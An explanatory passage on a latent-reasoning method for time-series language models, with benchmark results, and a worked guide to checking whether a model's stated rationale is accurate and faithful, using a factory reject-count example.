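The teacher's loss covers both the rationale and the answer. The mismatch is the average difference between the two internal states across all the model's layers, weighted by λ, which is usually 10. After training, only the student answers questions.

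Chen and colleagues compared Lapras with direct answers and written steps on the five tasks described earlier. The table gives the average F1 score, which here gives equal weight to each possible answer in a task:

| Average F1 (percent) | Direct answers | Written steps | Lapras |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatTS-7B | 63.5 | 57.7 | 68.5 |
| OpenTSLM-1B | 49.4 | 52.9 | 59.3 |
| SLIP-1B | 57.9 | 57.6 | 62.7 |
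| ITFormer-0.5B | 44.5 | 44.2 | 44.0 |

Lapras's largest gain over written steps was 10.79 points, for ChatTS-7B. That model had done unusually badly with written steps, and its gain over direct answers was only 5 points. ITFormer-0.5B didn't benefit. On SLIP-1B, Lapras generated 6.9 to 23.9 times fewer tokens than written steps, depending on the task, and was 5.9 to 15.1 times faster.

The teacher accounts for much of the benefit, but not all. SLIP-1B's average accuracy was 62.3 percent with direct answers, 68.4 percent with Lapras, and 64.3 percent when the researchers removed the matching but kept the six vectors. Lapras still needs written rationales for training, and a model that had seen the answers wrote many of them.

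The main drawback is that users can no longer read the reasoning. Chen and colleagues try to recover it by converting each vector to text with the model's own output layer. In their examples, the text includes descriptions of the series and inferences that lead to the answer. They present this as a way to audit the model.

The decoded text needs to be tested like any other explanation. The training doesn't require each vector to decode into a true statement, and a few readable examples don't show that the text reflects what determined the answer.

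On sleep stages, SLIP-1B was 78.2 percent accurate with one vector and 78.1 percent with six. The other five vectors didn't improve accuracy on this task, even though text decoded from them may look like a chain of reasoning. They did help with the real-world decisions in TSR, where accuracy rose from 54.9 to 67.3 percent. To test a particular explanation, researchers could replace one vector with the corresponding vector from another series and check whether the answer changes as the decoded text implies.

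### Checking one rationale

A user can check an important rationale with a spreadsheet and a few further questions to the model. Suppose a factory counts the rejected parts in each of ten shifts and services the machine after shift 5:

8, 11, 9, 7, 10, 12, 9, 16, 11, 12

The rule is to call an engineer if three shifts in a row each have more than 10 rejects. A model writes:

"Rejects averaged 9 per shift before the service and 12 after it, peaking at 16 in shift 7. The service made the machine worse. The average since the service is above 10, so the rule applies and the engineer should be called."

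The first step is to list the claims and recalculate each one. A language model can write the list, but a person should check the list against the original text because model judges vary so much in accuracy.

| Claim | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects averaged 9 before the service. | 45 / 5 = 9 | True |
| They averaged 12 after it. | 60 / 5 = 12 | True |
| They peaked at 16 in shift 7. | Shift 7 had 9 rejects, and shift 8 had 16. | Wrong shift |
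| The service made the machine worse. | The averages alone can't show this. | Unsettled |
| The rule applies. | Shifts 8 to 10 had 16, 11 and 12 rejects. | True |

The next step is to test whether chance could explain the apparent pattern. If the service had no effect and the shifts are independent, any five of the ten counts were equally likely to come after it. There are 252 ways to choose five, and in 18 of them the two averages differ by at least 3. The p-value is therefore 18/252, or about 7 percent, which is weak evidence of a change.

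The test is valid only if the user chose to compare the periods before and after the service without first searching the data for a break. It is also unreliable if results from one shift tend to resemble those from the shift before, perhaps because a tool is wearing out. Even a much smaller p-value wouldn't show that the service caused the change, since the factory might have received a poor batch of material at the same time.

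The next step is to check the inference. The model applied a rule about three consecutive shifts to an average, so its conclusion is correct but doesn't follow from the reason given. The misplaced peak doesn't affect the conclusion.

The last step is to change the series so that the average and the rule point to different answers, and ask again. Each version needs several runs, each in a new conversation, because the answers may vary. The corrections are best left out of the prompt because they could change the recommendation by themselves, as they did for some models in the stock tests.

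| Series | Average since the service | Correct answer | Answer based on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | Call | Call |
| Shift 9 changed from 11 to 10 | 11.8 | Don't call | Call |
| Shifts 6 and 7 both changed to 5 | 9.8 | Call | Don't call |

If the model's answers match the last column, it is probably using the average, as it wrote. Its stated reason is then faithful, but the method will fail again whenever the average and the rule give different answers. If it answers "call" every time, it may not be using these readings. If it gives the correct answer every time, its recommendation is more reliable than its explanation.
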